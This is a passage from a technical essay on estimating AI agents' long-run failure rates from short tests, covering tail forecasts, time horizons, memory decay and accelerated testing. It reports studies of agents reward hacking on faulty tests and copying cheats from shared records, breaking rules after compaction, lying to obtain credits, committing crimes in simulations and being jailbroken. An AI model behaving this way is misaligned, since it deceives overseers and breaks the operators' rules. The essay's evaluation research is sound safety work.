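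A short test rarely provides enough data to determine the shape of a distribution's tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity scores of a model's answers with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail shape differed by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 extreme observations in each group, whereas the straight-line forecast uses ten. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that extreme value methods generally face this shortage of data, because only a small part of any sample bears on the extrapolation. The estimated shape also depends on the scale used. In Zhou's analysis, the same toxicity scores seemed to have a heavy tail as probabilities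 and a nearly exponential one as log-odds.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into noise, curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of input that the test happened to miss. With a line fitted to ten points, noise raises forecasts on average, which fits the finding that about two-thirds of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts were too high. Missing a rare kind of input lowers them. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line described only the ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one attack.

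The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast of how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word was too low for all of them. In one of the worse cases, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test.

They propose training the model until its tail follows the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. But training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

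### More queries, but not more time

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their formula includes the number of queries, n, but not the period over which they arrive, so it gives the same forecast for 365,000 queries whether a thousand copies handle them in a day or one agent handles them over a year. The method therefore helps when a longer deployment means more queries, provided they are of the same kind as those in the test.

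Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a small number of attempts at each harmful request to predict the success rate after many more. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to exploit. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They warn that the fitted values may change if a different set of requests is used.

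An agent's growing notes make such a change likely, and small differences in input can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They could still forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have appeared in both the set used to make the forecast and the set used to test it.

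A change in the mix of queries can also make a forecast much less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their extremes. A test set drawn from last month's real traffic may therefore not predict failures in a busy season with new kinds of request.

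Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability so far to track how close the system is to failure. For the agent in the running example, each new forecast could use that month's requests and the notes the agent had at the time. It would still cover only further cases like those, not the requests or notes of later months.

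## Predicting long tasks from short ones

The forecasts so far treat a year of service as many separate cases. But in a dispute that lasts six weeks, a mistake in the first week can spoil all the work that follows. No operator has time to run hundreds of six-week disputes before release. Testing the individual steps is quick, so an operator might try to use those results to calculate how often the AI would handle a whole dispute correctly.

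The simplest calculation assumes that a task has n steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that the task fails if any step fails. The probability of completing the task is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it gets 99.9% right, it finishes the 100-step task 90% of the time. The probability of success falls to one half at n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain in step accuracy that looks marginal on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

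Measurement errors grow in the same way. Suppose the operator tests 1,000 steps and 990 succeed. The 95% range for p is about 98.4% to 99.6%, so the predicted success rate on a 100-step task is anywhere from 20% to 68%. Even if all 1,000 steps succeed, by the rule of three p could still be as low as 99.7%, and the success rate on 100 steps as low as 74%.

### Tasks with a half-life

If all steps take equally long, pⁿ is equivalent to a constant hazard rate λ. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then exp(−λt), and the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln(2)/λ, its half-life. Ord (2025) proposed this reading of METR's task-length data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* On this reading, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, measured in human working time.

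A half-life would make extrapolation easy. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the longest task that an agent completes with probability q would be ln(q)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. This is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

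Ord drew exponential curves through six agents' success rates and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one, but he did not test the fit formally. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was more than 20%. They may be better at correcting failed steps, or the average may combine people of different ability.

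### How well the model fits newer agents

METR's figures have risen quickly since then. METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

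The times measured for humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, but a certificate concerns a single model.

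Analysts have since fitted Weibull curves, the kind that described the fuel pumps, to METR's data. The probability of success on a task of length t is then exp(−(t/s)^κ) for some scale s. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over the course of the task if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Fergus Hamilton's estimate that κ is 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Ord himself concluded in February 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

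The difference matters most at the high success rates an operator would want. The table gives the longest task that an agent could complete at each rate if it succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time.

| Success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

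For tasks longer than 12 hours, the order reverses. At 24 hours, the constant hazard gives 25% success and the falling hazard gives 35%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, so any quoted figure comes from a curve. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Success on real work also departs from a constant hazard, being lower than predicted on short tasks and higher on long ones. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's analysis of the same company's data, puts the 80% horizon at 16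 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks. A constant hazard that gives 46% at three hours would put it at about 52 minutes.

However, a curve can fall even if agents do not become safer as a task goes on, because runs on harder tasks tend to fail sooner. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight hours. The average hazard starts at 39% per hour. After eight hours, the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so the average hazard among the surviving runs is 9% per hour, although the hazard within each task has not changed. OpenAI's data contain such a mixture, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. Zhao proves that a falling curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

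The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. An operator who saw little difference between tasks of 3 and 30 minutes and extrapolated to five-hour tasks would be too optimistic.

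### Running the same task again

Running each task more than once helps to show whether the hazard differs between tasks or changes during them. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, which is also the chance of finishing a task twice as long. Across a mixture of such tasks, double successes at one length should be as common as single successes at twice that length, provided the mixture is the same at all lengths. If single successes become as rare as double successes before twice the length, the hazard rises within tasks.

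Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For the strongest models, the match typically came at about 1.3 times the length in METR's older set of tasks and 1.4 times in the newer one. No model showed a clearly falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is less secure because, in the newer set, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound within a task, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations because METR does not run the same task at several lengths.

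Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task, which an average from single runs can't show. Suppose an agent resolves 80% of disputes when it tries each one once. If it has an 80% chance of resolving any dispute on each try, it will resolve about 33% of them five times out of five. If it instead always resolves the same four-fifths of disputes and never the rest, that figure will be 80%.

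Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. If the hazard were constant in each task, it would be four times shorter.

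### The horizon residual

The product of the step probabilities is useful even if it is wrong, because it provides a baseline for the actual result. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each with probability 80% when tested separately. If nothing else goes wrong, it completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A success rate of 41% on the long task would therefore not indicate a special weakness over long periods. A rate of 10% would mean that the failure rates on the separate repairs don't fully explain the result.

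Peng and colleagues measure the gap by the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed) = ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41 nats.

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and 1.41 nats means that the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as its separate results implied. To find P_expected, the tester divides the task into stages that each have a clear pass condition. The tester then starts the same agent, with the same tools and memory, from a prepared checkpoint before each stage and multiplies the success rates. The four repairs need not be equally hard.

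If the tester also records success at each stage of the full run, the residual splits into a sum with one term per stage. Each term is ln(q/r), where q is the stage's success rate from the checkpoint and r is its success rate in full runs that have passed all earlier stages. In the example, the four repairs might contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The tester would then investigate the third repair first, although the damage may have started earlier and only become visible there.

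The residual excludes the effect of ordinary compounding, but it does not identify the cause of what remains. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, a long transcript may distract the model, or the agent may have lost track of its goal. To tell these causes apart, the tester has to change one at a time, for example by clearing the transcript while keeping the code. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of the 71 runs in which the context was compressed partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have needed it more often.

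A negative residual means the agent did better on the whole task than its results on the separate stages implied. It may have learned something in one stage that helped in the next, or corrected an earlier mistake. A negative residual can also come from averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose half of all disputes are easy, with 100% success at each of four stages, and half are hard, with 60% success at each stage. The average stage success is 80%, and its fourth power is again 41%. But the agent completes 56% of the disputes, because the failures are concentrated in the hard ones. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the stage success rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

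The choice of checkpoints can even change the sign of the residual. A prepared checkpoint may reveal where the fault is, which the agent would otherwise have to find, or it may not fit the solution the agent would have chosen. If reasonable ways of dividing the task give residuals of opposite signs, Peng and colleagues would report the range and draw no conclusion.

The estimate also requires many full-length runs. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 of the full task, five of them successful, Peng and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.3 nats, or a shortfall of 1.7 to 10 times. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs. An operator could measure the residual for disputes of two, four and eight stages to see whether it grows. If it stayed near zero, the product would be a more credible forecast for somewhat longer disputes, but calculating the residual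 for any length requires running disputes of that length.

### When agents inherit their own work

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested composition on real software by giving seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains were three bugs long. In one condition, each bug started from code that included the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs. In the other, the model continued from the code it had produced while working on the earlier bugs. Average success per bug was 58.9% in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

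The drop came entirely from the later bugs. GPT-5.5 solved about 62% of first bugs in both conditions. On third bugs, it solved 76% when it started from clean code but only 28% when it started from code it had already edited. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the basic set-up, 318 were on bugs that the same model had solved from clean code. The earlier fix had usually left something out in the cases where Jin and colleagues could trace the cause to a shared file. Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next hardly helped (the average was 36.9%), probably because the damage was in the code.

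Jin and colleagues did not calculate a horizon residual, but their results give a rough estimate. The models solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started from clean code, close to the 20.4% predicted by 0.589³, and in 17.0% when they started from their own code. The residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16 nats, which is surprisingly small compared with the fall in success per bug. A chain counts as solved only if every fix works, and an agent whose first fix worked starts the second from fairly sound code, so most of the harm comes in chains that have already failed.

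*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) supports this explanation. In 1,996 comparisons, agents did worse when they started from code that earlier agents had changed. About two-thirds of those starting points already failed some earlier test, and the agents rarely repaired these failures. Where the earlier tests still passed, the agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers' own.

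The product can therefore work fairly well for a task that ends at the first failure but badly for a service that continues after failures. The customer-service agent will keep running all year despite its failures, so the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% is the more relevant warning.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents develop a codebase through a series of milestones, each of which becomes available when the agent has finished the work it depends on. Peng and colleagues report that agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted milestones independently, but that the best score when they worked continuously was 38.03%. On the scikit-learn project, one agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Simple compounding probably does not explain that whole drop, unless scikit-learn's chain is much longer than average. The benchmark averages 14 milestones per project (98 across seven projects), and at 93.2% each,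 the last milestone in an unbroken chain of 14 would still succeed 37% of the time. The residual, meaning the part of the drop that compounding does not explain, is unknown because nobody has multiplied the independent results along the chains of dependence.

Errors in a model's conversation history can lead to later mistakes, just as errors in code can. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that only execution could fail, and then altered the earlier answers in the conversation. At the same point in the task, with a history in the same format, models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

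This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, is hard to see in a short test. An agent with a 1% chance per step of making its first error will complete 82% of 20-step tests without an error, and those tests can't be used to measure its error rate after an error. In a dispute of several hundred steps, a first error is almost certain, and much of the result depends on the error rate after it. Sinha and colleagues used an artificial task, so the size of the effect in real service is unknown. An operator could measure it by planting mistakes in the agent's earlier work and counting the errors that follow.

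### Agents that repair their mistakes

The product model assumes that agents never recover from mistakes, but they sometimes do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growth of METR's time horizons partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a case from ChainSWE in which two agents found the same bug in sqlglot, a library that translates database queries, and both made too broad a change. Claude Code stopped after the tests for that bug passed, but its change had broken ten other tests. The other agent had a record that related tests had passed earlier and an instruction to run them again. When one failed, it withdrew the change and made a narrower one.

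An agent that can recover from its errors can finish much longer tasks. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but finds and fixes 90% of them, it behaves like one with an error rate of 0.1%, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. A test that stops at the first error would make the agent look much worse than it is.

The agent in the sqlglot case recovered because it saw a test fail and could undo the change. A customer-service agent rarely gets such a clear signal. It can correct a wrong address in a form, and the operator may be able to recover a refund, but nobody can take back another customer's personal data once the agent has disclosed it. For a limit on serious violations, the operator should therefore count the first error even if the agent later finishes the task.

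## How behaviour changes as an agent accumulates state

The agent in the running example starts its year of service with 30,000 cases behind it and ends with 395,000. Its weights stay the same throughout, but its notes and files, which are part of its input, keep changing. Let s_t be the agent's state after t cases, and v(x, s) the probability of a serious violation when it handles case x in state s. The violation rate is then

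p_t = average of v(x, s_t) over the cases x that customers bring, with s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t),

where U stands for whatever the agent's software does to update its memory and files after each case. The rate can drift even if the mix of cases never changes. Coding agents that inherited errors from their own earlier edits were one example. A test of fresh copies measures v only near the starting state.

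### Four ways in which memory degrades

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how agents with fixed weights get worse, and distinguishes four mechanisms of decline.

Compression loses information when the agent writes or rewrites its notes, because it has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. A customer-service agent might shorten "never write to the home address; a former partner opens the post" to "prefers email". Interference occurs when the right note is still in memory but the agent finds a similar one instead, such as another customer's order number. Revision errors occur when a fact changes and the agent uses an old version. Questions about a fact's history, such as how many times a customer has changed address, are even harder because the answer depends on every update. Maintenance errors result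 from the operator's actions, such as replacing the model that writes the notes.

The benchmark tests ten memory systems and six models in six scenarios, including a project manager's records and a developer's plans for a codebase. It comprises more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. A program generates the conversations, so the correct answer is known at every point and scoring needs no judge. In one history, the user mentions a library membership number in an early session, and an uncle's and a cousin's numbers come up in later sessions. In the main experiments, the user states all the facts in the first eight sessions, and the researchers ask about the same eight at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50.

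The table gives the share of correct answers at the first and last checkpoints for four ways of remembering.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search over the stored history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notes that the model edits itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Running summary of older sessions | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

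With Claude Haiku 5.5, all four designs scored between 91% and 98% at session 8, so a tester who stopped there would have had little reason to prefer one over another. By session 50, their scores ranged from 8% to 97%. A stronger model helped a lot when the model kept the notes itself, but much less with search, because a model cannot use a passage that the search does not return.

These curves are not forecasts for a real service, because the generated histories pack the competing material of 200 sessions into 50. A real agent might decline more slowly. The curves also measure recall rather than rule-breaking, although an agent that confuses two customers' details may well disclose personal data.

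Wrong answers were often hard to notice. With search, GPT-4o mini seldom answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, partly because the instructions asked for only a name or number. When Zhu and colleagues set a task that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to the user's gym, accuracy was lower still, and only a minority of the wrong replies included a request for the missing detail. Reviewers who check only whether replies read well would miss most of these errors.

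The study measured maintenance errors by replacing, at session 30, the model that wrote the memory and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run. Systems that store passages or extracted facts lost almost nothing, but systems that keep rewriting their memory could retain fewer or more facts after the change. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a running summary from the older Haiku 4.5, the summary lost an additional 64% of the facts it had held at session 8. When GPT-6 Luna took over notes from GPT-4o mini, 21% more of the facts survived. Results varied widely between histories, but an operator cannot assume that a better model will maintain existing notes better.

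### Finding the stage at fault

A wrong answer may come from writing, retrieval or use, and each needs a different repair. Zhu and colleagues separate them by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect substitutes. They first measure accuracy A₁ with the system as it is. They then replace the search with one that always returns the relevant items from the agent's own memory, which gives A₂. Finally, they bypass the memory and hand the model the relevant passages of the original conversation, which gives A₃. Both substitutes also return the competing facts, without marking which is which. The errors are

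retrieval = A₂ − A₁, writing = A₃ − A₂, use = 1 − A₃,

and they add up to 1 − A₁, the total error.

In one history, a user's budget app worked with one bank and an acquaintance's app worked with another. At session 50, six of seven memory systems named the acquaintance's bank instead of the user's. Perfect search corrected three of the six. The other three gave the right answer only when they received the original passages, because their memories no longer connected the user's app with its bank.

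The model rarely made use errors when it saw only the relevant passages (2% to 3% at session 50), but the rate rose to 20% for one system, Mem0, when the researchers mixed the same passages into the material the model had been working with. Zhu and colleagues treat the three figures as a guide to where to look for causes, not as an exact breakdown of them. An operator could repeat the substitutions on days 10, 20 and 30 of a test to find out which stage is getting worse.

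### Rules that disappear from summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. A rule that appeared only in the conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the consequences in 1,323 episodes with seven models. Each main episode states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After a single summary, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In episodes that never included a rule, the models took the action it would have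 banned 47% of the time.

The difference comes from whether the summary kept the rule. Among the episodes that a judge model checked, none of the 90 whose summaries kept the rule had violations, compared with 38% of the 315 whose summaries had lost it. Some of these episodes included an attempt to get the rule removed. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. Removing the rule led to violations in 60% of cases, and putting it back reduced them to zero. A long conversation without a summary produced none, so length alone was not the cause.

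Violations increased most for company rules, such as those on spending limits and outside email. They rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. The agent in the running example would probably still refuse to disclose personal data but might forget that large refunds need a supervisor's approval.

The 30% applies only to requests that break a rule, after a deliberately short summary. If one case in 500 involved a request for a large refund without approval, and the agent granted 30% of those, it would commit one violation per 1,667 cases, which is still six times the operator's limit.

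Losses also build up over repeated summaries. In another of Chen's experiments, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked this in programming tasks that needed many summaries and whose instructions included three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the software explicitly asked the model to keep constraints.

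If every rule had the same chance of disappearing at each summary, the loss at the first summary would imply that about 2.9 of the three rules were gone by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, which suggests that some rules are more likely to survive than others, or that some models are more likely to keep them. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, so an average across models describes neither of them well.

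For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly changed with the number of summaries. Agents can reread their files to see what they have built, but a rule about how to build it may exist only in the summary. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary omitted 6% of users' requirements for the product, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. In their own programming tasks, cheating started before the first summary, so they did not find that losing the rules caused it.

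The number of summaries depends on how much text the agent processes, so a busy agent may reach its thirtieth within days. A month-long test can therefore reveal this kind of drift if it includes requests that the rules forbid. The operator can also prevent much of it. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message (the operator's fixed instructions, which the software did not summarise) or when the software reinserted the rule after every summary, which took about 47 tokens. A stability claim should therefore list where the rules are kept as one of its conditions. It should also list the model that writes the summaries, because GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

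### Learning from harmless experience

Some agents store records of past tasks and consult them when they face a similar task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes such agents in a simulated household, with a safety check every 20 steps. All the stored experience came from harmless tasks, yet the agents soon became much more likely to carry out harmful requests. Their compliance rate then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline, so the plateau in the shorter runs would have been a poor predictor of long-term safety.

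*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time before the agent accumulated memory and 20.6% afterwards. Neither result depends on forgetting. A record full of completed tasks may simply make the agent more likely to complete the next one.

### Five simulated towns

State can also accumulate between agents, in their relationships, shared rules and grudges. Akkil and colleagues simulated five towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and differed only in their underlying models. Each agent kept a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships, and could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents. The researchers counted every successful theft, assault and act of arson as a crime.

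| Model in the town | Recorded crimes over 15 days | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rapid rise until all agents had died, within four days | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Steady rise throughout | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Very few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | Rapid rise, then a plateau | 3 |

Agents in the town without crimes still committed fraud. They asked others for credits, claiming to have run out, when the ledger showed they had some left. The researchers confirmed 18 such frauds there, more than in any other town. The towns would therefore have ranked differently in a stability claim about honesty than in one about crime.

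The crime curves separated within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues conclude that it looks feasible to predict the outcome of a long run from a short early period. They ran each town several times and report that the general pattern was the same each time, but they show only one run per town. The five curves show that towns with different models behaved differently, but not that the early part of a run predicts the rest. If every run with a given model ends the same way, the name of the model is enough to predict the outcome, and the first week adds nothing. To test the claim, researchers would need many runs of the same town that end differently, and they would have to commit to a forecast for each run after its first week.

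More than "several" repetitions are also needed. By the formula behind the rule of three, five matching runs would leave open, at 95% confidence, a chance as high as 45% that the next one would turn out differently. A week is also nearly half of the 15 days, whereas the operator in the running example wants to predict a period twelve times as long as the test. One town had already died out by the end of that week.

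### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a smaller change of state, a single entry in a record that agents share. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were to report the fault and not to write code just to satisfy the test.

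In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in the record to 86% with one and 94% with three. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

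Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating if the cheat stayed in the record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. A cheat left in the record shows later agents that cheating is possible and how to do it, however it is labelled.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one that always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached 12%. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took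 over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

These experiments used one kind of task, in which honest work always failed a test, and most began with a planted cheat. How often a first cheat occurs in real use is still unknown. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents seem to have picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board. It is unclear how strongly the board influenced them, because agents would probably have found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

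### Gradual changes and jumps

A short test is most informative about changes that begin early and continue in small steps, such as the loss of rules over successive summaries or the crowding of memory with similar facts. Cheating in a large network also looks gradual because the share of agents affected rises from round to round, even though each agent may change abruptly. An operator can measure such a rate several times during the test to see whether it is rising, but a curve can level off and later get worse, as it did for the household agents.

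*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems complete 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows that used a model of agents' behaviour instead of real agents. They follow from the simulation's assumptions, so running more simulated workflows would make them more precise without adding evidence about real agents. They are hypotheses to test and cannot support a stability claim.

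Steady accumulation can also produce a sudden failure when it reaches a limit. In AgingBench's 200-session runs, Zhu and colleagues varied how often a fact changed and asked an agent with search three questions about the fact.

| Versions of the fact | Current version correct | Previous version correct | Number of versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% |
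| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

Accuracy on questions about the current version barely changed between 6 and 10 versions, then collapsed once there were more versions than a single search returned. A tester who asked only about the current version and stopped at 10 would have predicted almost no decline. Accuracy on the harder questions had already begun to fall by that point, and an engineer who knew the search limit could have predicted roughly where the collapse would come.

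In another example, a running summary included a user's favourite cosmetics brand, and the software cut off the end of the summary whenever it grew too long. The agent answered correctly at every checkpoint up to session 30 and wrongly from session 35. Meanwhile, the line about the brand had moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%, so its position was a sign of the coming failure even while the answers were still correct.

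Other changes are sudden, with no such build-up. In one of AgingBench's runs, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 of its notes in a single update after session 24 and kept five. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports abrupt changes in a service scenario, triggered by specific incidents in the agent's experience. An accepted cheat in a shared record also causes abrupt change, as does changing the model that maintains a memory.

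If jumps happen at random, the chance that a test contains one depends on the test's length. Suppose that a jump occurs once in 60,000 cases on average and raises the agent's violation rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 until somebody resets its memory. A test of 30,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no jump, and would then usually show no violations. The following year's 365,000 cases have a 99.8% chance of containing at least one jump. Without a reset, the operator should expect about 305 violations that year, against a limit of 36. If the operator noticed each jump and reset the memory within a day, the expected number would fall to about ten.

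An operator can also cause a jump on purpose during the test, by planting an accepted cheat, replacing the model that writes the notes or deleting most of them. This measures how much worse the agent becomes after a known kind of jump, but not how often such jumps will occur in service, and it cannot cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

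## Tests that speed up time

An operator who cannot wait a year may try to fit a year's worth of change into a month. Engineers do this in accelerated tests of physical products by raising a stress, such as temperature or voltage, that speeds up a known failure process. They record how long the product takes to fail and convert that into time in normal use. The acceleration factor is the ratio of time in normal use to time in the test. A 30-day test would need a factor of about 12 to cover the 365 days of the running example.

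### The Arrhenius law

For failures caused by chemical reactions, engineers usually calculate the factor from the Arrhenius law. Molecules react only if they have enough energy to get over a barrier, and more of them have it when they are hot. The acceleration factor is

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)],

where Ea is the activation energy (the height of the barrier), k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins.

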